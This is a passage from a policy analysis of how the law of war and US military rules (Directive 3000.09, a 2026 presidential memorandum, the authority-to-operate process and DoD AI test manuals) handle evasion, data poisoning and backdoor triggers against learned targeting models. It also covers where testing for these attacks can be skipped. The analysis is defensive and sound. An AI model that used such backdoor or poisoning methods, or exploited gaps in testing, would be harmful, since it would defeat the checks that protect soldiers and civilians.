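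Boothby argues that a state doesn't use force merely by taking peaceful measures to limit another state's ability to use AI-enabled weapons against it, provided the measures don't harm third countries. Poisoning that only hides trucks seems to fit this description, though it might still be illegal for other reasons. Breaking into the developer's server is a cyber operation and may violate the other state's sovereignty. Painting sheds at home for a foreign drone to photograph isn't a cyber operation and doesn't violate sovereignty.

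Once the war starts, it helps to separate planting the data from using the trigger. Kwik considers poisoning in general less likely to count as an attack under the law of war than showing the model an adversarial pattern, because the opponent can't know when, where or how the deployer will use the model. He considers backdoors the most likely of all to count, since the opponent decides when the error happens.

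The legal character of a backdoor therefore depends mainly on how the opponent uses it. Painting an orange square on a truck to hide it from the detector is a ruse, however the backdoor got into the model. If the trigger makes the detector classify people as soldiers, giving orange bags to civilians is an attack on those civilians.

Poisoning without a trigger is more troubling. An opponent might make a model generally too quick to identify people as combatants. Kwik gives the example of a system that the deployer won't use until the following month. He considers the harm too uncertain to expect a proportionality calculation, though the opponent may have broken the duty of constant care. If the opponent did everything in peacetime, it is doubtful that even that duty applies, because it covers military operations during an armed conflict and the only later act is the deployer's decision to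 use the weapon.

The deployer also has more time to find the problem than it would with a painted roof, so Kwik thinks it is reasonable to expect more checking. But he accepts that a state could carry out its weapon review in good faith and still miss a well-hidden backdoor. A state that collected its training data carelessly would have a weaker defence.

### Why "cyber attack" is the wrong general term

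In ordinary speech, a cyber attack can be any hostile act against a computer. In the law of war, calling an act an "attack" triggers a set of duties, and calling it "cyber" leads lawyers to apply tests written to cover hacking. The table shows what would go wrong in each of the four cases.

| Case | A more accurate description | What calling it a "cyber attack" could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern hides a tank | Ruse | A commander has to weigh proportionality before using camouflage |
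| A machine takes a tank for an ambulance | Perhaps perfidy, if people die; misuse of an emblem is disputed | Lawyers look for violence and overlook the false claim to protection |
| A machine takes civilians for combatants | Attack on civilians, by physical means | Lawyers ask who hacked the gun, although nobody did |
| Data poisoned in peacetime | Depends on how the data got in and what it does later | Governments treat it as a use of force before it has harmed anyone |

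Classing every adversarial input as an attack could also endanger civilians who try to hide from drones. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An army might claim that someone is doing so by wearing a patterned shirt so that an enemy drone won't recognise them, even though this hurts nobody.

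## Do autonomy policies distinguish hacking from attacks on learned models?

Calling a painted roof a cyber attack can lead lawyers to apply the wrong rules, and similar wording in policies on autonomous weapons could lead engineers to run the wrong tests. The most detailed of these policies is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. DoD issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023.

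### Which texts are in force

The 2023 edition of the directive should already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

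The 90 days ended on 3 September, and DoD does not appear to have published a new directive. Two weeks later, the Military Times report on a congressional hearing, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), still cited the 2023 text as current policy.

An unpublished revision could exist. The secretary must by law notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but the notice need not be public. It would have been due on 3 October for an update signed on the last permitted day. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days.

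The main international text is also up for review. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, will hold their next review conference in November 2026. For now, the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that they agreed in 2019 remain in place.

### How the directive describes attack

The directive requires designers of weapon systems, including a missile with a learned model on board, to build in cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms. It does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", which other policies govern. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, telling reporters that DoD saw no need to add "a cyber requirement". He was referring to these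 cyber systems, not to the cybersecurity of weapons.

The glossary defines a failure as any loss of intended function, and lists causes that include enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. Hacking is one item in that list, and several of the others need no access to a computer. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that DoD treats every attack on an autonomous weapon as hacking.

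The list wasn't written with learned models in mind, though. It dates from the Department of Defense (2012) edition, published two years before Goodfellow and colleagues explained how small changes to an image fool a network, and was probably meant to cover things like flares and inflatable tanks. That edition, as amended in 2017, cites DoD's cybersecurity instruction first among its references and has a separate enclosure on verification and testing, so security and testing were already separate duties.

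DoD's directive requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapons work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 edition had only "adaptive adversaries".

Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

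Suppose DoD arms the drone, and the reviewers approve it expecting enemies to use nets, smoke and inflatable decoys. An opponent then starts painting computed patterns on trucks. If DoD retrains the detector on painted trucks, it has a modified version and a new expected countermeasure, so a new review may be due. If DoD leaves the detector alone, there is no modified version, so on a literal reading nothing triggers a review, even though the weapon now faces a threat nobody has assessed.

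Officials could read the clause more generously, but it still depends on somebody expecting the pattern.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to the reconnaissance drone. Yet the drone's detector may determine which trucks a weapon can fire at. CSIS considers treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. For a detector that only finds targets, where DoD draws the boundary of a weapon system may matter more than whether the directive mentions evasion.

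### What the June memorandum adds

The memorandum is a good guide to the revision, because the new directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's policy. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, but does not specify whether "integrity" covers the output of an unaltered model.

The definition is broader about what needs protecting. It covers a "technology stack" that includes data pipelines, labelling systems and models, so it seems to include poisoning by a dishonest labeller.

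The White House text of the memorandum uses the phrase "adversarial attacks" once, in its definition of "AI incident response", which means preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data. The defined term never appears outside that definition, so the public part of the memorandum assigns no duty that depends on it. The only attack on learned models that it names in an instruction is malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. This resembles what NIST calls model extraction.

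The memorandum requires AI systems to be designed to be robust, but it does not list robustness among the properties that testing and other measures must assure. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which would cover a roof painted by an enemy. The listed properties are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. Reliability means working without failure "under given conditions", and those conditions may not include an enemy's paint.

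Another clause directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that the forces depend on. Read literally, this would require DoD to ensure that adversaries cannot degrade a system even by using paint to fool its model. The clause mentions contracts as one means of compliance, which suggests that it was written with vendors in mind. It followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

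More specific wording may follow. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to write baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI. White House officials will review both before publication, and some of the test methods may be classified.

### Older and international texts

In the summary of its first AI strategy, released in February 2019, DoD promised to fund research into systems that are more resilient, "including to hacking and adversarial spoofing". The "and" suggests two different threats, but the second is ambiguous. "Adversarial" may be the technical term, in which case the phrase means something like an evasion attack, or it may only mean that an enemy is doing the spoofing, which would also cover false GPS signals.

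In the same passage, the strategy promises new approaches to testing and calls defensive cybersecurity of hardware and software a precondition for using AI securely. A precondition may not be sufficient, so the strategy doesn't claim that protecting the computers will protect the model.

The 2019 guiding principles under the Convention come closest to treating the two kinds of attack as one. Under these principles, states that develop or buy such weapons should consider physical security and non-physical safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". This wording makes cybersecurity the remedy for both hacking and spoofing. Cybersecurity is a suitable remedy for hacking and for false data that an intruder inserts into a network, but not for a false GPS signal or a painted roof.

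The word "including" leaves room for other safeguards, and the principles also call for risk assessment during testing. The principles aren't binding, and the members had to agree on them by consensus, so one phrase in brackets isn't good evidence that the members held a particular theory of security.

NATO's principles of responsible use, published with its AI strategy in 2021, do not name any type of attack. They require testing of the safety, security and robustness of AI applications within well-defined use cases. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, uses almost the same wording, with "effectiveness" in place of "robustness". Both closely follow the ethical principles for AI that DoD adopted in 2020. Because both documents seem to have adapted the same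 American sentence, the fact that neither mentions evasion or poisoning is not much evidence of what dozens of governments think about these attacks.

That sentence is weak in practice because a developer could define the drone's use as finding trucks in standard military colours, and testers could then stay within that use without ever showing the drone a pattern. The NATO strategy addresses the problem more directly than the principles it contains. It warns that opponents will try to exploit "defects or limitations" in the alliance's AI, and recommends security certification that includes stress tests. The warning comes close to describing a model-level vulnerability, because a model's limitations are distinct from flaws in a network's security.

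*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, is closer to the Convention's wording. Its reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and explains "secure" as a robust approach to cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. A requirement to protect against evasion would have to be inferred from the word "robust".

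The EU AI Act, which excludes military systems, names data poisoning and evasion separately in its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The table compares the wording. "Implied" means that a general term plausibly covers the attack.

| Text | Intrusion | Tampering | Spoofing | Evasion | Poisoning | Test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD AI strategy summary (2019) | Named: "hacking" | Not named | Named: "adversarial spoofing" | Possibly the same phrase | Not named | No; promises research and new test methods |
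| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Named: cyber attacks | Named: anti-tamper mechanisms | Named | Implied: decoys, other countermeasures | Implied in part: supply-chain infiltration | Yes, against realistic countermeasures in general; none specified |
| Convention guiding principles (2019) | Named: "hacking" | Not named | Named: "data spoofing" | Unclear | Unclear | No specific test; risk assessment during testing |
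| Political Declaration (2023) | Implied: "security" | Implied: "security" | Not named | Not named | Not named | General testing of safety, security and effectiveness |
| NATO principles (2021) | Implied: "security" | Implied: "security" | Not named | Implied: "robustness" | Not named | General testing of safety, security and robustness |
| British reliability principle (2022) | Implied: cybersecurity | Implied: cybersecurity | Not named | Implied: "robust" | Not named | General testing of reliability |
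| June 2026 memorandum | Implied: confidentiality, integrity | Named: unapproved modification | Not named | Implied: "adversarial attacks", robustness | Implied: data pipelines and labelling | General testing; standard methods to follow |

None of the seven texts explicitly names evasion or poisoning, and none requires a separate test for either. The first claim of the conflation thesis is right to that extent. It is wrong about the directive in one respect, because the directive lists physical and electronic deception separately from cyber attack.

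### Does "countermeasures" already cover evasion?

DoD's dictionary defines countermeasures by their aim, which is to make enemy activity less effective. A pattern that hides a truck from a detector has that aim, so the term covers it. If an inflatable tank counts as a cause of failure under the directive, it would be odd to exclude a roof painted to fool a detector.

Broad wording also stays applicable longer than a list. If DoD had listed known attacks in 2012, it would have left out adversarial patches, and a list written today might leave out attacks that researchers discover next year. Testers may also treat a list as complete and test only for the attacks on it.

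The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which countermeasures are "realistic and practicable". The directive would allow a test director who shares Zhang and colleagues' doubts about such attacks to leave out computed patterns. It would also allow another director to include them, citing the rooftop patterns that Du and colleagues filmed from a drone.

Suppose the testers choose nets, smoke and inflatable decoys, and the armed drone identifies the real truck in all 60 trials. If it actually failed 5% of the time, a run of 60 successes would be unlikely:

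chance of 60 successes in a row = (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the drone fails less than 5% of the time against this mixture of countermeasures. That result doesn't cover painted trucks, because none of the 60 trials included one. A report that the weapon "worked against realistic countermeasures" would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that painted trucks were never tested.

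The word "adaptive" is just as vague. The attacker in an adaptive attack knows the defence, but the directive's adaptive adversary need not, and might only be an enemy who changes tactics after losing some trucks. One test team could print a patch from an old academic paper, and another could compute a new pattern using the detector's weights. Both could claim to have tested against an adaptive adversary, although the second test would be far harder to pass.

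Poisoning fits the broad reading less well. "Infiltration" of the supply chain covers a corrupt labelling contractor, but it hardly covers a scene staged for the drone, which would have to come under "other enemy countermeasures".

### Do unnamed attacks go untested?

Engineers may test for an attack that no policy names. The 2019 strategy names "adversarial spoofing" but requires no test for it. The directive requires tests that could include evasion, though it never uses the word. When engineers invited eight Marines to sneak past DARPA's detector, they did not need a policy that listed the Marines' methods, such as somersaults and cardboard boxes.

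DoD also names poisoned data in its guide to AI cybersecurity, so the directive's omission of it doesn't show that the department has overlooked the problem. A weapons programme may have to follow both documents.

On the other side, test time is scarce, and a programme manager is more likely to spend it on something a reviewer will ask about. According to the NOTUS news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how DoD would mitigate the risks of a rapid update if a revision speeds up fielding or compresses testing. If testing does get shorter, an evasion test that no text requires by name would be one of the easier things to drop.

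Neither argument settles what DoD does in practice, and there is little public evidence of it. DoD has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress will receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service. That report could list every approved weapon without describing what testers tried against it.

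The revision could require the right tests without listing attacks. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, not only how autonomous it is. Military Times reported his warning that such systems can fail differently from traditional software, including by producing very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. A directive that required reviewers to ask this question about every weapon could add tests for those that contain a learned model. Reviewers would then have to ask about hostile inputs and hostile training data even when the enemy had not yet tried either.

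## What does an authority to operate assess when a system contains a learned model?

A weapon that passes review under Directive 3000.09 still needs an authority to operate (ATO) before anyone can use it. The unarmed reconnaissance drone, which the directive doesn't cover, needs one too. The second claim of the conflation thesis is that a system can get this approval even if nobody has tested its model for evasion or poisoning.

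Officials decide whether to grant an authority to operate (ATO) by following the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the US process for selecting, assessing and monitoring security controls on government systems. A security control is a numbered safeguard from a government catalogue, such as a rule on passwords or a check that nobody has altered a file. DoD (2022) sets out its own version of the process in Instruction 8510.01. The authorizing official grants or refuses the ATO and accepts whatever risk remains.

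### One drone, seven steps

1. Prepare: The programme names the people responsible, assesses the risks and defines its security requirements. The authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, which fixes what the decision will cover. For the drone, that might be the aircraft, the radio link and the ground station.
2. Categorize: The system's owner works out how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. If soldiers rely on the detector's boxes to find enemy trucks, a loss of integrity could kill them.
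3. Select: The owner picks controls to match and adjusts them to the mission.
4. Implement: Engineers put the controls in place. They might add logins to the ground station, encrypt the radio link and have the drone check the hash of its model file.
5. Assess: An assessor checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect. The assessor's report also includes results from developmental and operational tests.
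6. Authorize: The authorizing official reads the evidence and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: The team tracks changes to the drone and its surroundings, and keeps testing the controls for as long as the drone is in service.

Someone could raise the possibility of a painted roof in the risk assessment at the start. Otherwise, the first real chance to discover the problem is at the fifth step, and only if the tests include a truck with a painted roof.

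The official receives a package of evidence containing the security plan, the assessor's report and any plans of action and milestones, which list known weaknesses and how the programme will fix them. The official can grant an authority to operate, grant one with conditions, allow use for testing only, or refuse. Under DoD's instruction, the official must work for the government, have relevant expertise in the technology, and make the decision personally. The official can withdraw an approval at any time if the risk changes.

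Parts of the instruction conflict on whether a painted roof belongs in that decision. The glossary defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of certain harms from "a cyber-attack or breach within an organization's network", and painting a truck's roof does not breach a network. But at the sixth step the official has to consider the risk to operations and to people, and a drone that misses enemy trucks endangers both. Another clause requires programmes to rate a system's risk by the most severe threat to any single component. If the detector is the easiest part of the drone to defeat, its weakness would set the rating for the whole system.

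The text therefore gives an official good grounds to demand an evasion test, though an unwilling official could cite the glossary as a reason not to.

### The model counts as a component

DoD's guide to AI cybersecurity, whose second version came out on 14 July 2025, divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure layer, which is the computing, storage and network environment that hosts the model. The infrastructure layer needs an authority to operate (ATO), but "AI models do not need an ATO".

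The instruction exempts everything below the level of a complete system from full authorization, including hardware and ordinary software, so the detector is treated like any other component. Components go through a lighter process called "Assess Only". An assessor examines the model, the evidence goes into the package for the infrastructure layer, and the authorizing official makes one decision about the whole system.

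According to DoD, the evidence on a model should include:

- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components that went into it
- integrity checks, code review and checks on suppliers
- scans for known vulnerabilities
- records of where the model came from, how the developer trained it and what has changed since
- results from testing and evaluating the model

Only the test results could show whether paint can fool a detector. DoD requires "rigorous" testing of the model's performance, and repeat tests if engineers change the infrastructure layer to fix a security problem. It lists evasion among the threats in its tables but doesn't say how well a model has to withstand an attack. Developers are supposed to agree with the authorizing official on what a model must demonstrate before it moves to the next stage, and DoD concedes that no single set of cybersecurity criteria suits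 every case.

Programmes still need an ATO, but the guide is advisory. DoD describes it as "tailoring guidance and best practices", and programmes choose the suggestions they find appropriate and feasible. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The guide doesn't apply retroactively, although DoD wants organisations to use it when they update older systems and in their annual reviews of security controls.

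The detailed procedures for Assess Only are on a DoD website that requires official credentials, and they may be stricter than the public documents. If they include an evasion test for every detector, the second claim of the conflation thesis is much weaker than the public documents suggest.

### Whose job is performance?

Under DoD's guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance metrics "should inform risk decisions". The guide sets no performance standards. It refers readers instead to the Responsible AI Toolkit, published by the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, and to each DoD component's specific uses of AI.

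There is a reasonable case for this division of labour. A network security specialist has no particular insight into how many trucks a detector should find, and a commander may sensibly accept a mediocre detector if the alternative is none. David McKeown, then DoD's chief information security officer, made a similar distinction in 2024. His team had written an earlier set of AI guidelines for the RMF, and he told Federal News Network that many concerns about AI were cybersecurity concerns, but that many others were not and needed a broader framework.

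Evasion fits badly into this scheme because a missed truck is a performance failure that an enemy has caused on purpose. The people who measure accuracy and the people who assess security could each regard painted trucks as the other group's problem, and might reasonably assume that the other group had run the test.

One sentence in the guide does put the problem under cybersecurity. DoD writes that managing cybersecurity risk requires both the infrastructure layer and the model to be "free of exploitable vulnerabilities" and to work as designed. Taken literally, the requirement would probably rule out every current image detector, since researchers can fool even the most robust networks they have tested. But it plainly puts weaknesses in what a model has learned within the scope of the assessment.

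An accuracy figure in the package is of limited use unless the official knows which conditions it covers. Say the drone's detector finds 94% of ordinary trucks but only 20% of painted ones (both numbers are invented). If the enemy paints one truck in five, the detector finds:

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 79%

An official who sees only the 94% has no way of working out the 79%, and no reason to suspect that it differs.

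Suppose the testers did paint some trucks, and the package includes the 20% figure. Under the RMF, unresolved weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, and DoD expects programmes to close the items on it. This works for a default password, but retraining the detector would only partly fix the problem, so the item might stay open for years. The official could instead grant an ATO on condition that an operator regularly checks the raw video, or accept the risk in writing. Both seem like good outcomes, because the official would at least know about the paint when signing.

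### Weapons, retrained models and reused approvals

If DoD arms the drone, the drone becomes a weapon system and has to go through all seven steps. DoD also refers the drone's designers to security requirements for control systems and to Directive 3000.09. The detector still goes through Assess Only, even if it selects the targets, so arming the drone adds a review under the directive but no separate ATO decision for the model.

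An unarmed drone might count as an "edge device", which does its computing in the field. If DoD treats the drone as part of a larger surveillance system, the drone and its detector can both go through Assess Only, and the evidence on both goes into one package. If DoD treats the drone as a separate system, it has its own package. The authorizing official could therefore be deciding on one drone, or on a surveillance network in which the detector is a small part.

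According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", but the cybersecurity team must check that the model won't introduce unacceptable risk. The authorizing official makes the final decision, and a change in "risk posture" should lead to a new authorization.

This light treatment helps against evasion. When the enemy starts painting trucks, the developer needs to send out a retrained detector quickly, and a full authorization could take months. But a poisoned model could arrive by the same route. The rule is also somewhat circular. The team needs to know whether the new detector has changed the risk in order to decide whether it needs a fuller review, but it can't know this without testing the detector against hostile inputs.

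The enemy can also change tactics while the model stays the same. The RMF is more flexible in this case than the directive, whose clause on new reviews applies only to modified weapons. An authorizing official can revoke an ATO because the threat has changed, even if nobody has modified the drone, but someone has to notice the change first. DoD calls monitoring of an AI system's performance and security "of utmost importance", but expects others to set the standards for how often to check and how well the model must perform. It also allows officials to accept the risk of not monitoring if they document their reasons.

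Another part of the military may want to reuse the drone's approval. DoD calls this reciprocity and encourages it because it avoids repeating tests. The second organisation is supposed to review the test results and the package against its own use of the system.

Reviewing another service's test results before reusing them takes more care for a model than for a firewall. A hash check that worked for the Air Force will work for the Army, but a robustness result may not carry over, because it depends on what the camera sees. The decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated worked far better against a low camera than a high one. An Army unit that reused a test from high up and then flew lower would underestimate the decal's effect, even if its paperwork were correct.

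### Complaints about the checklist

Many people who use the authorization process think it already demands too much. In the CSET policy brief *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) calls it slow, duplicative and "checklist-driven". Carroll, a US Space Force major and former CSET fellow, drew on public documents and on interviews with people who approve systems, assess them or try to get them approved.

A search for official data on how long an authority to operate (ATO) takes found none. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects reported timelines of up to 36 months. The catalogue of security controls has more than 1,000 entries, of which several hundred typically apply to a military system, and officials differ on which ones they care about. The Department of the Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, who use different forms and have different expectations. Some programmes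 go "authorizing official shopping", looking for one who is available and undemanding.

Delay can be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's belief, and the brief gives no details that would let a reader check it. Even so, anyone who proposes another compulsory test for learned models has to address the danger of delay.

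Her account of the assessors is more worrying for the drone's detector than the delays are. In her imaginary example, a programme wants to buy a swarm of commercial drones with AI. The assessor has one or two weeks and no experience of AI systems. The assessor asks for some documents that are meaningless for a learned model or impossible to produce. The engineers then spend weeks translating between the two fields, and then the package joins a queue.

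The case is fictional, but Carroll makes the same argument directly. Assessing a model's training data and decision boundaries takes skills unrelated to completing an RMF package, and few people have both sets of skills. She also reports that authorizing officials, who may each be responsible for hundreds of systems, often lack deep knowledge of the technology they are reviewing. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction's requirement for relevant expertise.

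If she is right, putting an evasion test in the package would only partly solve the problem, because somebody also has to judge whether the testers attacked the model competently. That is hard for an assessor who has never computed an adversarial patch.

Carroll's main technical remedy is "continuous, automated AI red teams", which are AI agents that attack a system throughout its life to find ways in, as human hackers would. Once a system meets the most important controls, she proposes that officials rely on the agents' findings instead of treating the remaining controls as a checklist.

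The name can be confusing, because many people also use "red teaming" for tests of an AI model. Carroll's agents use AI to test military systems of any kind, including ones that contain no learned model. They might well find the weak password on the drone's ground station, but she doesn't propose that they paint patterns on trucks or search the training data for backdoors. Someone could build an agent that attacks detectors, but it would be a different tool and would still need a way to try its patterns outdoors.

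She also recommends that once one authorizing official grants an ATO, the other services should be able to field the same system automatically, within defined classes of system and with listed exceptions such as nuclear command and control. The agents would watch for new risks as the system spread. For a detector, automatic fielding would remove the review in which the Army might have noticed that its aircraft fly lower than the Air Force's.

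### Do the reforms reach the model?

An ordinary ATO approves a system as it exists at one moment. Under a continuous ATO, officials approve the process that produces the software, so developers can release updates without a new approval each time. According to Carroll, the Air Force software unit Kessel Run had such an arrangement by 2018, and DoD issued criteria for the whole department in 2024. Those criteria require continuous monitoring, active cyber defence and secure development practices. In its July 2025 guide, DoD said that its technology and AI offices still had to define criteria for AI systems.

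If those criteria include an evasion test, the development pipeline can run it on every new version of a model, so the drone's detector would be tested after each retraining. Without that test, the pipeline could release a more fragile detector every month with full approval.

In September 2025 DoD announced a broader reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Carroll lists its ten principles, which include automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and "cyber survivability". None refers to a model's robustness, although survivability could be stretched to cover it. She thinks the construct suits cloud software best and says it is unclear whether fielded AI systems, such as drone swarms, will benefit much. The construct was too new for her to judge its results.

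Congress has concentrated on speed. Carroll describes a section of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 that requires timelines for ATO decisions, a way to appeal against delays, and written reasons for them. An official who delays a drone's approval so that its detector can be attacked with printed patterns might now have to explain why. That seems fair, but it makes ordering the test a little less attractive, particularly if no rule requires it. The same section calls for regular reports on the workforce's qualifications, which could reveal how few assessors understand learned models.

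Other projects use AI to speed up the approval process itself. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* describes a pilot in which AI agents do some of the compliance work. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Katie Arrington, then acting chief information officer, announced a fast-track process that would use AI tools. These projects change who prepares or reads the documents. They could free people to examine the model, but neither announcement commits DoD to doing so.

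The latest change is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (DoW, DoD's other name) that took effect on 8 September and covers nearly all the department's software outside early research. One clause makes the research and engineering office responsible for establishing methods to validate models against operational data, including safety-critical behaviour. These may include learned models, but the clause follows one about digital engineering, so "models" may mean engineering simulations. Elsewhere, the instruction mentions "adversarial testing" alongside cyber ranges, without specifying whether the adversary attacks the network or the model.

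Most of its AI provisions concern AI that writes software, as Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and record the models and important datasets they used to generate or test software. These rules would help keep faulty code out of the drone's ground station, but have little to do with the drone's detector.

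One provision goes further and requires the organisation in charge of each "AI-enabled capability" to determine the risks of that particular use, verify performance benchmarks before deployment, and keep monitoring them in operation. The drone's detector seems to qualify. Harper doesn't mention any required benchmark for performance under attack, so the drone's owner could probably still choose a benchmark that includes no painted trucks.

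## Who else tests military models against attack?

An authorizing official reads test results but doesn't run tests. Defenders of the current process can therefore say that the conflation thesis looks in the wrong place, because an ATO was never meant to show whether paint fools a detector. DoD has a separate system for that, called test and evaluation, which has three main branches:

- Developmental testing looks for faults while engineers are still building the system.
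- Operational testing puts the system in the hands of ordinary troops under realistic conditions.
- Live fire testing traditionally meant shooting at a vehicle to see what it and its crew would survive. It now includes cyber and electronic attack.

This reply is partly right, because DoD's test rules cover attacks on learned models much more directly than its autonomy policy does.

### What the AI test manual requires

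The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect in December 2024, and the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed no changes to it in July 2026.

Under the manual, live fire testing "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". This is the clearest public evidence against the claim that military AI policy treats cyberattacks and adversarial machine learning as one kind of attack, because the manual names evasion and poisoning and requires testing for them.

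The definitions are also broad. Evasion means deliberately deceiving an AI system so that it gives inaccurate results or fails to do its job, which covers a cardboard box as well as a computed patch. Data poisoning means manipulating the data used in training, validation or testing. A scene staged for the drone's camera seems to fit this definition because, unlike the one in DoD's cybersecurity guide, it doesn't begin with an attacker who gains access to something.

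The glossary defines "extraction" incorrectly. The term appears in a list of attacks, where it should mean stealing a model. The glossary instead describes it as using AI to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary use of AI. A tester who relied on the glossary could misunderstand the requirement.

The duty to test for evasion has limits. The law behind live fire testing mainly concerns major systems that protect their users in combat, along with large munitions programmes, so a small reconnaissance drone with nobody on board may never have a live fire test. It would be more likely to go through operational testing, where the wording on adversarial attacks is weaker. Testing of a model there "may include" measuring its performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks". Under another clause, testing "will involve" scientific methods for evaluating models, but robustness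 to adversarial inputs is only an example of what to measure.

The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. It was written for models trained on labelled examples, such as the drone's detector.

DoD's rules give a lot of help to testers who do want to attack the detector. The programme manager must ensure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers are supposed to help write contracts that give them the trained parameters. With the parameters, they can compute a pattern against the real detector instead of a substitute. The test team must include experts in AI or autonomy, and the test strategy must include a plan for noticing changes in the system's environment that call for more testing. Such a plan could cover an enemy who starts painting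 trucks while the detector stays the same, a case that Directive 3000.09, read literally, does not cover.

The manual doesn't specify what the attacker should know, how many attacks to try or how well a model has to perform. Guidebooks, such as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), could give more detailed advice. But they explain how to meet requirements, which are set out in instructions and manuals, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre.

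### Which test comes before the ATO?

A second manual, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103, Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), requires cyber testing before every authorization decision under the RMF. Programme managers must give the authorizing official all current results for each ATO decision.

For AI, the manual tells planners to "consider" poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. It doesn't name evasion, though "other attacks" could include it. The manual then describes more than two dozen types of test, including penetration tests and bug bounties, but none is specifically an attack on a learned model.

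The glossary doesn't make clear how to classify a painted roof. It defines a "cyberspace threat" as one that works through an information system, by means such as unauthorised access or modification of information, which hardly describes paint. But it defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness that someone could exploit to disrupt a system's normal operations, and a detector that misses painted trucks has such a weakness.

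If a team did decide to include evasion, two of the manual's rules would be useful. Testers may not leave out a component because they expect it to fail, so a programme couldn't exempt its detector from testing on the grounds that researchers can fool every detector. Testers must also reassess the risk when new threats or methods of attack appear.

A system must complete its Risk Management Framework (RMF) assessment before the final readiness review for operational testing. At that point it may have a full authorization to operate (ATO) or only an interim authorization to test.

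| Type of test | Attacks on the model that the rules mention | Must it come before an ATO? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber developmental | Poisoning, extraction and "other attacks", for planners to consider | Yes |
| Operational | Adversarial attacks, as something the test may include | No; the RMF assessment comes first |
| Live fire | Evasion, poisoning, interrogation and extraction, all compulsory | Neither manual requires it |

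So the manuals require a test before the ATO but let programmes leave evasion until a later one. Nothing in either manual would stop a programme from getting its ATO before anyone had tested its model against evasion. The second claim of the conflation thesis still holds in this narrower form. A later test could still expose a weakness to evasion, and the official could then withdraw the approval.

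### Fewer people to check the tests

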